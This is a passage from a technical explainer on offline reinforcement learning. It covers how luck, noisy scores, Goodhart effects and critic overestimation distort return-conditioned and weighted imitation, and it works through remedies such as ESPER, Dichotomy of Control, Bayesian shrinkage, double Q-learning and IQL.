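0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52,

barely better than the 0.50 from choosing at random. Further rounds leave it there. The paper's title says that the method can diverge, but in this example it settles on a bad policy. Larger samples don't help either.

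As in the bin example, pooling the data from both goals erases the preference for the matching action. The outcomes would fully restore that preference in a deterministic environment, but they restore little of it when chance has this much influence. Štrupl and colleagues proved that the method cannot converge to the best policy whenever two goals require different final actions in some state and every action in that state has some chance of reaching either goal.

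Štrupl and colleagues (2025) also found that in some environments with chance, an arbitrarily small change in the response probabilities causes a large jump in the trained policy's success rate. A good result in a simulator would then be weak evidence of how the policy will perform in a real system whose probabilities differ slightly.

### Replacing luck with an average

A critic is the most direct remedy, because it averages over both winning and losing runs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare return conditioning with methods that learn a critic through the Bellman equation. The critic-based methods don't need a nearly deterministic environment or a well-chosen target return. They can also join the good parts of different trajectories, which return conditioning cannot do in general, even with unlimited data. But the critic's network must be able to represent the values that its own updates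 produce, and these methods are often unstable in practice.

Paster and colleagues instead keep return conditioning and change the label. Their method, ESPER, works in three steps:

1. A neural network sorts the trajectories into clusters. It trains to make the cluster informative about the demonstrator's actions but useless for predicting the environment's responses. A second network supplies the test by trying to predict the next state with the cluster's help.
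2. The program computes the average return in each cluster.
3. A policy trains on states and actions, with the cluster's average return in place of the return that the run actually collected.

In the gambling task, the right clusters are the three actions. The winning and losing runs of the first gamble then share the label −2.5, and only safe runs have the label 1. A policy conditioned on the label 1 therefore always takes the safe action.

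Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on two larger tasks. One is Connect Four against an opponent who plays perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to place a piece in the rightmost column. Half the data come from a player who drops pieces only in that column and wins when the opponent fails to block. The other is a shortened version of the sliding puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the player wins by building a 128 tile. The baselines are a Decision Transformer and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a critic-based method that deliberately keeps its value estimates low. The best possible average score is 1 on every task.

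| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are averages over three training runs, each at the best target return. ESPER matches or beats both baselines on every task. The critic-based method clearly beats the Decision Transformer on gambling but loses to it on Connect Four, so a method that averages out luck can still produce a worse policy when it makes learning errors. Return conditioning also depends on the choice of network. With a small network in place of the transformer, it scored only 0.24 on Connect Four, while ESPER still scored 0.99.

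In the 2048 experiment, increasing the training data from 5% to 100% of the dataset's 5 million steps did not improve the return-conditioned policy, but ESPER's results moved closer to its target returns.

ESPER depends on a good model of how the environment responds. If the second network predicts poorly, it cannot detect luck that has leaked into the clusters. In the gambling task, versions whose clusters helped predict the outcome performed worse. Paster and colleagues add that this kind of adversarial training is sensitive to its settings and that the clusters can differ between training runs. Yang and colleagues object that ESPER ignores randomness in the rewards. It also merges two different behaviours if they have the same average return, and the policy may then mix them.

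Dichotomy of Control gives the policy a learned code that summarises the future of the run. Training requires this code to share no information with any later reward or next state beyond what the history and the current action already reveal (zero conditional mutual information). The code can then describe what the demonstrator went on to do but not how lucky the demonstrator was. At run time, the program samples many codes, estimates the average return for each, and gives the policy the code with the highest estimate.

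Yang and colleagues proved that the policy's true average return then equals the estimate for its code. They call this property consistency, and it is weaker than optimality, because a code that carries no information would also satisfy it and the policy would be a plain clone. The method is useful when its codes separate good behaviour from bad.

One test of Dichotomy of Control used 1,000 samples from the problem in which demonstrators rarely choose the better action. When the better action succeeds 90% of the time and demonstrators choose it 10% of the time, return conditioning and cloning the successes both earn about 0.5, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible 0.9. In FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a slippery grid, the methods performed alike when 30% of the demonstrators' actions were random. When 70% were random, the Decision Transformer had little advantage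 over plain cloning, but Dichotomy of Control still learned reasonable policies. It also helped on simulated robots with added noise, most clearly on the harder ones. However, it cannot join the good parts of different trajectories.

An opponent's moves need a different kind of average than chance events do, or no average at all. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return in a game may only mean that the opponent was weak. To account for this, an earlier method, the Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer, replaces the observed return with the return against the worst-case opponent. But that label is accurate only if the rest of the game is deterministic. In games with dice or cards, it can reflect bad luck rather than a strong opponent.

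The consistency proof also assumes that rewards and next states in the data occur with their real probabilities, and that training makes no errors. The first assumption fails if the dataset leaves out unsuccessful runs, as it might when a team saves only its good demonstrations. All these remedies need those failures. A critic trained on only the 15 winning gambles would value the gamble at 1, and ESPER would give it the same label.

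## Selecting the top percentile on a noisy score

A score can misrepresent a demonstration's quality for reasons other than luck. A rater may be in a generous mood, a camera may record the wrong landing position for an object, or a value function may fit part of the data badly. Top-percentile filtering therefore keeps some good demonstrations and some whose scores were raised by errors. The damage depends mostly on whether the noise is larger for some demonstrations than for others, and on how often it is extreme.

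### The normal case

Suppose 1,000 demonstrations have a true quality Q that averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. Each gets a score S = Q + N, where the noise N averages zero, also has a standard deviation of 10, and is independent of quality. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The reliability r of the score is the share of its variance that comes from quality:

r = Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(N)).

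Here r is 0.5. For normal variables, the expected quality of a demonstration with a given score is

E[Q | S] = μ + r · (S − μ),

where μ is the overall average. A demonstration that scores 20 points above average is therefore, on average, 10 points better than average. Averaging this equation over the selected demonstrations gives

average quality of the selected = μ + r · i · σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, here 14.1. The selection intensity i is the number of standard deviations by which the selected group's average score exceeds the overall average. It depends only on the fraction kept: 1.755 for the top 10% and 2.665 for the top 1%. In units of σ, the gain in quality is reliability times selection intensity, or 0.88 for the top 10% and 1.33 for the top 1%.

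| Demonstrations kept | Average score | Average true quality | True quality if the score had no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Top 10% | 74.8 | 62.4 | 67.5 |
| Top 1% | 87.7 | 68.8 | 76.7 |

Regressional Goodhart is the difference between the last two columns, about 5 points for the top 10%. It is named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Other Goodhart effects, in which selection changes how the score relates to quality, matter more when choosing whose behaviour to copy.

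The winner's curse is the gap between the selected group's score and its true quality, about 12 points for the top 10%. Regression to the mean is more general, since it appears when noisy measurements are repeated, whether or not anyone uses the scores to choose. Scoring the top 10% again with fresh noise would lower their average from 74.8 to 62.4, and rescoring the bottom 10% would raise theirs from 25.2 to 37.6.

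Both gaps grow as the filter gets stricter, but the true quality of the remaining demonstrations also rises. In this setting, noise in the score makes filtering less effective but not harmful. Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% raises quality by 6.4 points, and the main drawback is that it leaves 10 demonstrations instead of 100.

### The optimizer's curse and shrinkage

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the winner's curse its name in decision analysis and showed that the chosen option turns out worse than estimated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options have the same true value and each is estimated with noise that has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average.

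The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because the best option then wins more often. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error that made the original paper understate the disappointment. When the true values are one standard deviation of noise apart, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54, rather than the originally reported 0.22, and the best option wins 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the overestimate is 0.07 and the best option wins 98% of the time.

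The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, in which case any choice is correct. A filter uses only the ranking of the scores, so inflated scores don't by themselves harm the policy. But they mislead a developer who expects the policy to perform at the level of the selected scores. The inflation can also enter training directly, for example when a critic takes the highest of several noisy value estimates.

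Smith and Winkler correct for this with Bayesian shrinkage, which combines each estimate with prior knowledge about the options. When the distributions are normal, this replaces the score S with μ + r(S − μ), pulling it toward the average μ. The top 10% then have an average adjusted score of 62.4, which matches their average true quality.

The adjustment requires an estimate of how much the true values vary. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler use a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can learn this spread from the options themselves. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) tests a newer version in simulations and on real data at Meta. This version reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

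Shrinkage can improve the selection only when some scores are noisier than others. If all the scores are equally noisy, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so a top-percentile filter keeps the same demonstrations.

### Unequal noise reverses the ranking

Suppose two groups of demonstrators record the same number of runs. The steady group's returns average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the erratic group's average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4. All the variation within each group is luck, and the returns follow normal distributions.

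A return of 0.8 is three standard deviations above the steady group's average but only one above the erratic group's. A filter that requires this return keeps 0.135% of the steady runs and 15.9% of the erratic ones, so more than 99% of the selected runs come from the erratic group, which is the worse of the two. The selected runs have an average return of about 1.01, but a policy that copies them earns 0.40, less than the 0.45 it would have earned by copying every run.

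A bar of 0.53 keeps 37% of the runs, and any higher bar favours the erratic group. A lower bar modestly favours the steady group, whose share of the selection peaks at 63% with a bar of about 0.37.

Shrinkage can correct the ranking if the noise in each group is known. Suppose true quality varies around 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A steady run that returned 0.7 has a reliability of 0.5, so its adjusted score is 0.575. An erratic run that returned 0.9 has a reliability of 0.06, so its adjusted score is 0.48 and it ranks below the steady run.

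This correction is appropriate only if the variation is due to luck. If the erratic demonstrators sometimes use a much better technique, their best runs are worth copying, and shrinking those runs' scores toward the average discards useful information.

The steady-or-gamble example has the same structure, because only the gamble involves luck.

| Demonstrations kept | Steady actions | Winning gambles | Losing gambles | Policy's value |
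|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 15 | 35 | 0.45 |
| Top 65% | 50 | 15 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Top 50% | 35 | 15 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Top 30% | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Top 15% | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0.30 |

The best filter removes only the 35 losing gambles. Any stricter filter also removes steady actions, because every winning gamble scores higher than they do. Keeping less than the top 30% is worse than copying everything.

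Russo's example with 100 actions shows the same pattern when good actions are rare. Ninety-nine ordinary actions have an average return of 0.5, but most of their returns are close to either 0 or 1. One special action averages 0.9 and usually returns something near that. The demonstrators choose all 100 equally often, so they average 0.504. The distributions Russo specifies imply the following results with unlimited data:

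| Success label | Probability of the special action after cloning | Policy's value |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Return above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Return above 0.9 | 2.7% | 0.511 |
| Return above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 gives about 2.6 times the improvement of the faithful label, because the special action nearly always passes and the ordinary ones usually fail. The gains are small in absolute terms because the special action starts at only 1%. Thresholds above about 0.97 do harm. At 0.99, the special action passes only 1.5% of the time, while the most volatile ordinary actions pass 14% of the time.

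### How often extreme errors occur

Even if the noise has the same distribution for every demonstration, the shape of that distribution affects the result. Noise has light tails if extreme values quickly become very rare, as in a normal distribution, and heavy tails if they remain fairly common, as in a power law. A simulator glitch that occasionally awards a huge number of points would produce heavy-tailed noise.

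El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied what happens to true quality as selection on the score gets stricter. They call the effect weak if further selection stops helping, and strong if it does harm. Their results differ by the type of noise:

- With normal noise, the correlation between score and quality among the selected falls toward zero, but extremely slowly.
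- With exponential noise and quality limited to the range 0 to 1, average quality rises and then levels off. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, it levels off at about 0.90, however strict the filter.
- With power-law noise and the same range of quality, average quality first rises and then falls back to the average of the unselected data.

The decline in the power-law case happens because only a huge error can produce an extremely high score. A good demonstration needs a slightly smaller error than a bad one to pass, but under a power law the two errors are almost equally likely. Good and bad demonstrations therefore pass at nearly the same rate, and the filter keeps a nearly random sample.

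A falling correlation can be harmless. In the normal example above, the correlation disappears but quality keeps rising without limit, a case that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls "benign".

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general versions of these results for noise that is independent of quality. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected group returns to the overall average if the noise has sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, and grows without limit if the noise has light enough tails and quality has no upper limit.

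Independent noise, like luck that affects all actions equally, cannot push the selected group's average quality below the overall average. With unlimited data, a filter can do worse than plain cloning only if the noise depends on quality in some way, as it does for the gamble. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an extreme case where the noise averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but has heavier tails where quality is lower. In that case, the selected group's average quality falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

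Lighter-tailed noise doesn't necessarily help when noise and quality are related. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which large errors occur mainly at low quality, and stricter selection drives the average quality of the selected items toward zero. When the threshold is already very strict, raising it tenfold divides this average by about 100 if the noise has a shape parameter of 3, and by about 1,000 if the noise has lighter tails, with a parameter of 4.

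El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough limit on how strict a filter should be, based on the correlation between score and quality. At a correlation of 0.9, they advise keeping at least about half the candidates. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This limit is far too cautious for normal noise. In the example with 1,000 demonstrations, the correlation is only 0.71, yet keeping the top 10% raises average quality from 50 to 62.4. The limit is more relevant when developers know little about the noise or have reason to expect extreme errors.

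There is little direct evidence about which kind of noise real quality labels have. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks trained to score text in place of a human rater. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal, but its scores for random strings were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also think errors in practice are probably not independent of quality.

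### Easy starts

A return also depends on the situation in which a run began. Suppose 100 runs divide equally between objects placed near the robot and far from it, and between careful and careless operators:

| Starting position | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 25 runs, return 0.9 | 25 runs, return 0.8 |
| Far | 25 runs, return 0.5 | 25 runs, return 0.4 |

Keeping the top 50% keeps all the near runs, careful and careless alike, and none of the far ones. The filter does not select for better operator behaviour, and it removes every example of reaching a distant object. The example involves no randomness, and every return is accurate.

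The result is worse if careful operators usually get the difficult starts. If they handle 80% of the far starts and 20% of the near ones, 80% of the selected runs are careless. A policy that treats near and far objects similarly would then learn to be careless with both.

Ranking runs within each starting position fixes this. The careful runs are the top half of each group, so the filter keeps the same number of demonstrations, but all of them are careful and both positions are represented. Methods that subtract the state's value from the return, or compare the return with the best one available from that state, apply the same idea without separate groups.

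Filtering by success also favours easy situations. Russo proved that a state's share of the successful data equals its share of the original data multiplied by V(s)/ρ, where V(s) is the success rate from that state and ρ is the overall success rate. If a language model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and attempts both equally often, the easy problem supplies nine times as many successful answers. With unlimited data, this imbalance doesn't bias the choice of action within a state, but with limited data the model has few examples of the hard problem to learn from.

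Ranking within groups has limits. If every run of a task failed, the top half is still all failures, so the filter may also need a minimum standard. The filter also discards half the runs of a task even when all of them were excellent. Small groups make the ranking depend more on luck, and groups that are too broad still mix easy starts with hard ones.

### Coverage and sample size

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and no randomness in the environment, a policy cloned from the top percentile of runs has an average return at least as high as the filter's cut-off. The guarantee requires the selected runs to include every possible starting state. In the near-and-far example, the top 50% includes no far starts, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

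A filter that keeps a fraction p of N demonstrations leaves pN for training. The part of the error bound that comes from limited data is inversely proportional to the fourth root of pN, so keeping the top 10% makes that part 1.8 times as large as it would be with all the data, and keeping the top 1% makes it 3.2 times as large. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual error may be smaller.

Long tasks make the problem worse because excellent runs can be extremely rare. If demonstrators choose correctly half the time at each of 20 steps, only about one run in a million is correct throughout. A filter that keeps only perfect runs would therefore need millions of demonstrations. With a critic, training can use correct actions from different runs, even if no single run contains them all.

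An experiment by Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows how ranking whole runs can miss useful behaviour. A simulated object moves around a plane, receiving a reward of 1 for each step in a central goal region and −1 for each step in a ring around it. The demonstrations are random walks. A walk that reaches the goal usually spends more time in the ring than in the goal, so its total return is negative, while a walk that avoids both scores 0. A filter on return would therefore tend to discard the runs that reached the goal. Return-conditioned policies trained on this data never achieved a positive return.

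### Remedies for a noisy ranking

Averaging k independent scores of the same demonstration divides the noise variance by k. In the example with 1,000 demonstrations, scoring each one four times raises the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, and the average quality of the top 10% rises from 62.4 to 65.7, out of a possible 67.5. Extra ratings don't remove an error that all the raters share.

Recording more demonstrations can work slightly better than scoring the same ones again. With 4,000 demonstrations scored once each, the 100 highest-scoring ones have an average quality of 66.5. But this advantage depends on the noise being normally distributed, and a new demonstration usually costs much more than another rating.

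A developer can't remeasure a recorded return, because the run happened only once, but can average the returns from several runs by the same demonstrator. For the steady and erratic groups, comparing one run from each identifies the better group 60% of the time. Averaging ten runs from each group raises this to 78%, and averaging 100 raises it to 99%.

Using separate ratings for selection and evaluation removes the winner's curse from the reported result. If a developer chooses demonstrations with one set of ratings and evaluates them with a new, independent set, the average of the second set is an unbiased estimate of their quality. This corrects the estimate but does not improve the selected demonstrations.

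The same precaution applies to choosing the percentile. Suppose a developer trains policies at three different cut-offs, tests each in 50 episodes, and keeps the best. If all three truly succeed 50% of the time, the winner's measured success rate will average about 56%. Testing the winner in new episodes removes this bias. Published results can contain it too. For example, Brandfonbrener and colleagues report each method's best setting, based on the same episodes they used to choose it.

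A milder cut-off keeps more data and protects against unequal and heavy-tailed noise, but it lowers the average quality of the selected data when the score is reliable. The exponential weight that Nguyen and colleagues use avoids a hard cut-off, although it can still favour lucky runs. In one dataset, a run at the 90th percentile gets 37% of the weight of the best run.

No general formula gives the right cut-off. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that one cannot predict where optimising a proxy becomes harmful without knowing the mathematical form of the gap between the proxy and the goal. They are concerned with general-purpose AI, where they think crossing that point could be irreversible. In top-percentile cloning, a developer who can test policies safely can train at several cut-offs and measure the results. Without such tests, the developer has to rely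 on assumptions about the noise, which may be impossible to check from the scores alone.

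## Errors in learned value functions

A critic pools many demonstrations, so it avoids much of the noise in a single return. But it learns partly from its own estimates, so one error can spread to many actions. In weighted imitation the learner usually works offline, from a fixed set of recordings, so it cannot try an action to check its estimated value.

### Learning from the next estimate

Suppose a robot has to pick up a can. It first approaches from the left or the right, then chooses a grip, and the reward is 1 if it lifts the can. Demonstrators approach from each side equally often. From the left, their grips succeed 60% of the time. From the right, they use a firm grip that succeeds 50% of the time and a quick grip that succeeds 30% of the time. They use the two grips equally often, so 40% of attempts from the right succeed.

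The critic can learn the value of a grip from observed rewards. The training target is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, and with enough examples the two estimates settle at 0.5 and 0.3. An approach earns no reward of its own, so its target is the critic's estimate for the position it leads to. Training a critic on its own estimates is called bootstrapping. The correct value for approaching from the right is 0.4, but if the critic's estimate for the right-hand position is 0.9, it learns 0.9 for the approach too, and the recorded approaches contain no evidence of the error.

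In a longer task, the error spreads back over more steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an overestimate of 0.4 in one state still adds 0.24 to the estimate 50 steps earlier, if every run follows the same path.

Adding the same error to every value estimate does no harm, because it leaves every advantage unchanged. But van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that real errors differ between states and actions. Bootstrapping then spreads wrong information about which states are better than others.

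### The highest of several noisy estimates

Many critics use Q-learning, which assumes that the learner will take the best available action in the next state. The target is

r + γ · max Q(s′,a′),

where the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′. Because of the winner's curse, this maximum is too high on average.

Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and the estimate for each is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The higher estimate is 0.6 in three of the four equally likely combinations and 0.4 in the fourth, so it averages 0.55, although each estimate is correct on average.

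Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of this bias for m equally good actions whose errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε. The target is then too high by an average of

γ · ε · (m − 1)/(m + 1).

With ε = 0.1 and no discounting, the bias is 0.033 for two actions and 0.082 for ten.

Small biases matter because neighbouring steps on the way to a goal have nearly equal values. Thrun and Schwartz calculated how large the error in the value estimates, ε, can be before Q-learning should be expected to fail on a task that gives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before it. For a 60-step path with five actions at each step, the limit is about 0.009, less than 1% of the reward. In their simulated robot task, one of the less successful networks often overestimated values by 10 or more, although the total reward for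 a run could not exceed 1.

Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that the errors can arise even without random noise in the data. They fitted curves to the exact values of ten equally good actions, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states for each action. At almost every state, the highest of the ten curves was above the true value. More flexible curves matched every known value but were less accurate between them, which made the overestimation worse.

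They also compared estimates with actual returns on Atari games, which had no randomness in this test. The critic of DQN, an earlier game-playing system, consistently overestimated the returns of its own policy. In the two games with the largest overestimates, scores dropped when the overestimation began.

Their remedy, double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to choose the next action and another to evaluate it, just as fresh ratings are used to evaluate selected demonstrations. In the two-action example, the second estimate of the chosen action averages 0.5. The version for deep networks uses an older copy of the same network for the second set, so the errors are not fully independent. It still brought the estimates much closer to the actual returns and raised the scores on several games.

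### Actions that nobody recorded

Double Q-learning helps less when both sets of estimates are wrong in the same way, which can easily happen for actions that are missing from the data. Suppose a hook grip from the right would succeed 10% of the time, but no demonstrator ever tried it. The critic's network still outputs a value for it, perhaps 0.9, because the grip resembles successful ones in other positions. A robot that learned by trial and error would try the grip, usually fail and correct the estimate, but an offline learner has no such failures to learn from.

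Taking the maximum value over all possible actions makes matters worse, because the more unrecorded actions there are, the more likely it is that one of them has a large overestimate. Researchers call this extrapolation error. More demonstrations help only if they include the missing actions.

Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) restricts the search by training a model to generate actions like the recorded ones and having the critic choose among samples from that model. CQL instead trains the critic to give low values to actions outside the data. Both approaches involve a trade-off that *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) describes. The more freedom a method leaves for improving on the demonstrators, the more it is exposed to wrong values.

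In the CRR paper, Wang and colleagues measured how much worse a method can perform without a restriction. On a task with a simulated running humanoid, an ordinary critic-based method without one scored 1, compared with 382 for plain cloning and 586 for CRR with exponential weights. BCQ scored only 22 despite its restriction. The unrestricted method did very well on several easier tasks, and it beat plain cloning by 855 to 386 at swinging up a pole. Task scores don't show how much of each failure came from wrong values.

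### How the errors reach recorded actions

Weighted imitation never copies the hook grip, because no demonstration contains it. Extrapolation error can still distort the weights on recorded actions, because those weights come from a critic whose training can use values for unrecorded actions.

Errors can enter a critic through its training targets. If the critic takes the maximum over all grips, approaching from the right gets a target of 0.9 and approaching from the left gets 0.6. Both approaches are in the data. A filter on positive advantage would keep only the approaches from the right, and a policy that then used the demonstrators' usual grips would succeed 40% of the time, compared with 50% for plain cloning.

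AWAC and CRR reduce this risk by averaging over the policy's own actions instead of taking the maximum. Since the policy imitates the data, it should rarely choose the hook grip. With an estimate of 0.9, the policy would have to choose that grip more than 40% of the time before the right-hand approach looked better. But a critic can output values far outside the range of possible returns. If the estimate were 3, choosing the grip 8% of the time would be enough.

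The other route is through the baseline V, which the method subtracts from Q to get the advantage. Suppose the policy chooses the hook grip 25% of the time and splits the rest equally between the recorded grips. With the false estimate of 0.9, the baseline for the right-hand position is 0.525, so even the firm grip has a negative advantage and a filter would discard every recorded grip in that position. With the correct value of 0.1, the baseline would be 0.325 and the firm grip would have an advantage of +0.175.

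Exponential weighting is less sensitive to a wrong baseline, because the error doesn't change the preference between the recorded grips at a given position. But if the baseline is too high, that position has less influence when the network fits many states at once.

CRR estimates its baseline by averaging the values of a few actions sampled from the policy. Wang and colleagues found that using few samples can overestimate the advantage and let poor actions through the filter. They also tried using the highest sampled value as the baseline instead of the average, deliberately relying on the maximum's upward bias to make the filter stricter. This raised the score on a finger-turning task from 755 to 833 but lowered it on the running humanoid from 412 to 226.

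Recent methods still train critics on the policy's own actions. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by advantage-weighted cloning. To compute the critic's target, they had the policy generate an action in the next state and used the lower of two critics' values for it. The policy averaged 89.0 on simulated locomotion, compared with 82.3 for unweighted cloning with the same kind of policy, and 80.6 compared with 66.3 on maze tasks. It scored higher on all 15 tasks, so the critic's errors did not outweigh its benefits there.

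### When the critic learns luck

A critic averages out chance only if its training procedure takes an average. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), by Kostrikov and colleagues, shows how easily a critic can fail to do so. IQL is designed to estimate the value of the best recorded action in each state without evaluating unrecorded actions.

IQL does this with expectile regression, which fits a value m by minimising the average of

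|τ − 1(x < m)| · (x − m)²

over the training targets x. The term 1(x < m) is 1 when the target is below m and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 the result is the ordinary average. At τ = 0.9, targets above m count nine times as much as targets below it, so m moves toward the high end. As τ approaches 1, m approaches the highest target.

The simplest approach would be to fit the critic to the sampled targets by expectile regression, but this favours high targets whatever their cause. Each target is an observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state, so it can be high because the action was good or because the environment happened to move to a good state. Kostrikov and colleagues describe a target of the second kind as a "lucky" sample.

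The steady-or-gamble dataset makes the effect visible, because only the gamble's return varies.

| τ | Gamble's value from individual outcomes | State's value from individual outcomes | State's value from average action-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

At τ = 0.9, a direct fit gives the gamble a value of 0.79, above the steady action's 0.6. A direct fit of the state's value gives 0.75, although no action there has an average return above 0.6. An earlier action that led to this state would then look better than one that led to a guaranteed return of 0.7.

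IQL avoids this by using two functions. It fits Q to the sampled targets with an ordinary squared error, which averages over chance outcomes and gives 0.6 for the steady action and 0.3 for the gamble. It then uses expectile regression to fit V to these Q values, which vary only between actions. The last column of the table shows the resulting V, which approaches 0.6 and never exceeds it. IQL then trains the policy by cloning, with weights that grow exponentially with Q − V.

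This separation depends on Q accurately averaging over outcomes. In a task with camera images or continuous movements, the same action in exactly the same state may occur only once, so the network must average over similar examples. If it fits a single lucky transition too closely, the luck inflates Q, and the expectile favours the inflated value.

### Crediting the action with the next state

Some methods learn only V, not Q, and estimate the advantage as V(next state) − V(state), plus any immediate reward. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, use this estimate for policies that must reach a given goal. They note that it is biased in stochastic environments because it assumes that the action caused the transition.

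If the next state in the steady-or-gamble example already reflects the win or loss, this estimate gives the same labels as the observed return minus V. A filter on positive advantage then keeps the winning gambles along with the steady actions, and the policy earns 0.53. With a correct Q, the filter would keep only the steady actions, and the policy would earn 0.6.

If V is exact, these estimates average to the true advantage over many repetitions of the same action. But weighted imitation turns each transition into a weight before any averaging, so unlucky outcomes no longer cancel lucky ones. The one-step estimate still contains less luck than a full return, because V averages over everything that happens after the next state.

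Zhou and colleagues also fit V directly to sampled transitions with expectile regression, so V is too optimistic when outcomes depend on chance. They report that this works well in practice, and they test it on simulated locomotion, object manipulation and puzzles. Those results do not show that it would work in tasks where the same action often leads to very different states.

### What each remedy gives up

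| Remedy | Error it reduces | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rewards over more steps | Errors spread by bootstrapping | More chance in the label, and a closer tie to what the demonstrator did next |
| Lower of two critics' values | Overestimates that the critics don't share | Values that can be too low, especially where the critics disagree |
| Penalty for uncertainty | Overestimates of unfamiliar actions | Rejection of good actions that are rare in the data |
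| In-sample learning, as in IQL | Errors about unrecorded actions | No estimate for better actions that nobody recorded |

Thrun and Schwartz suggested including more observed rewards in the target. If the target uses only observed rewards, it becomes the full return, and a lucky outcome can then make a poor action look good.

The best number of observed steps can change during training. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a shared policy for 16 two-armed robots on tasks such as restocking shelves and making tea. The robots execute actions in short chunks. For tasks lasting several minutes, the offline targets covered ten chunks, because rewards were rare and one-chunk targets could pass them back only slowly. Once the robots were collecting new data, one-chunk targets worked better, possibly because human operators sometimes took over and a longer stretch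 could mix the operator's behaviour with the policy's.

IQL and the robot fleet both take the lower of two critics' values, a common precaution. In the example of two actions worth 0.5, with errors of 0.1 in either direction, the lower of two independent estimates averages 0.45 for each action. The maximum of the two lower estimates averages 0.49, slightly below the true value. If the critics make the same errors, however, taking the lower value changes nothing and the maximum still averages 0.55.

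Adding pessimism to correct overestimation can lead to underestimation. In *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026) tracked the difference between estimated values and actual returns on six simulated control tasks. One method they tested added more pessimism to a method that already used the lower of two critics' estimates, and it clearly underestimated the returns on two tasks.

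Their own method subtracts a random penalty that grows with the critic's uncertainty, and it also gives uncertain examples less weight. It scored 40% higher on average than the standard method it extends, but because it makes both changes, it is hard to tell how much the penalty contributed. On a walking task, performance was stable for penalty settings between 0.6 and 1.2 but unstable at 1.4.

All these experiments used online learning, where overestimation may sometimes help. When Gao and colleagues added occasional noise with a positive average to the rewards, the standard method did worse on two tasks but better on a third. They suggest that overestimation may have encouraged exploration on the third task. An offline learner cannot explore, so overestimation would give it wrong values without that benefit.

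In the robot fleet, the amount of optimism in the training target depends on the state. The value model predicts a distribution over the values of recorded actions, and the target uses a lower point in that distribution when the prediction is more uncertain. This raised the average offline score over eight tasks to 0.88, from 0.84 with a fixed setting at the same average level. One restocking task rose from 0.85 to 1.00, but packing shoes fell from 0.90 to 0.86. The fleet's policy follows the critic's gradient instead of using weighted cloning, and the comparison measured task scores, not value errors.

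Higher values can be correct, because a better policy earns more. Oren, van der Vaart and colleagues (2024), in *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms*, added expectile regression to an online method and varied τ. Performance improved up to τ = 0.8 and then declined. In most environments the method improved without any increase in overestimation, so a developer cannot judge a critic by the size of its values alone and has to compare them with actual returns.

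In-sample learning removes errors about unrecorded actions, but an upper expectile still favours recorded actions with overestimated values. With the same two actions and τ = 0.9, the estimated state value averages 0.54, almost as high as the 0.55 from taking the maximum. This helps explain why IQL also needs to use the lower of two critics' estimates.

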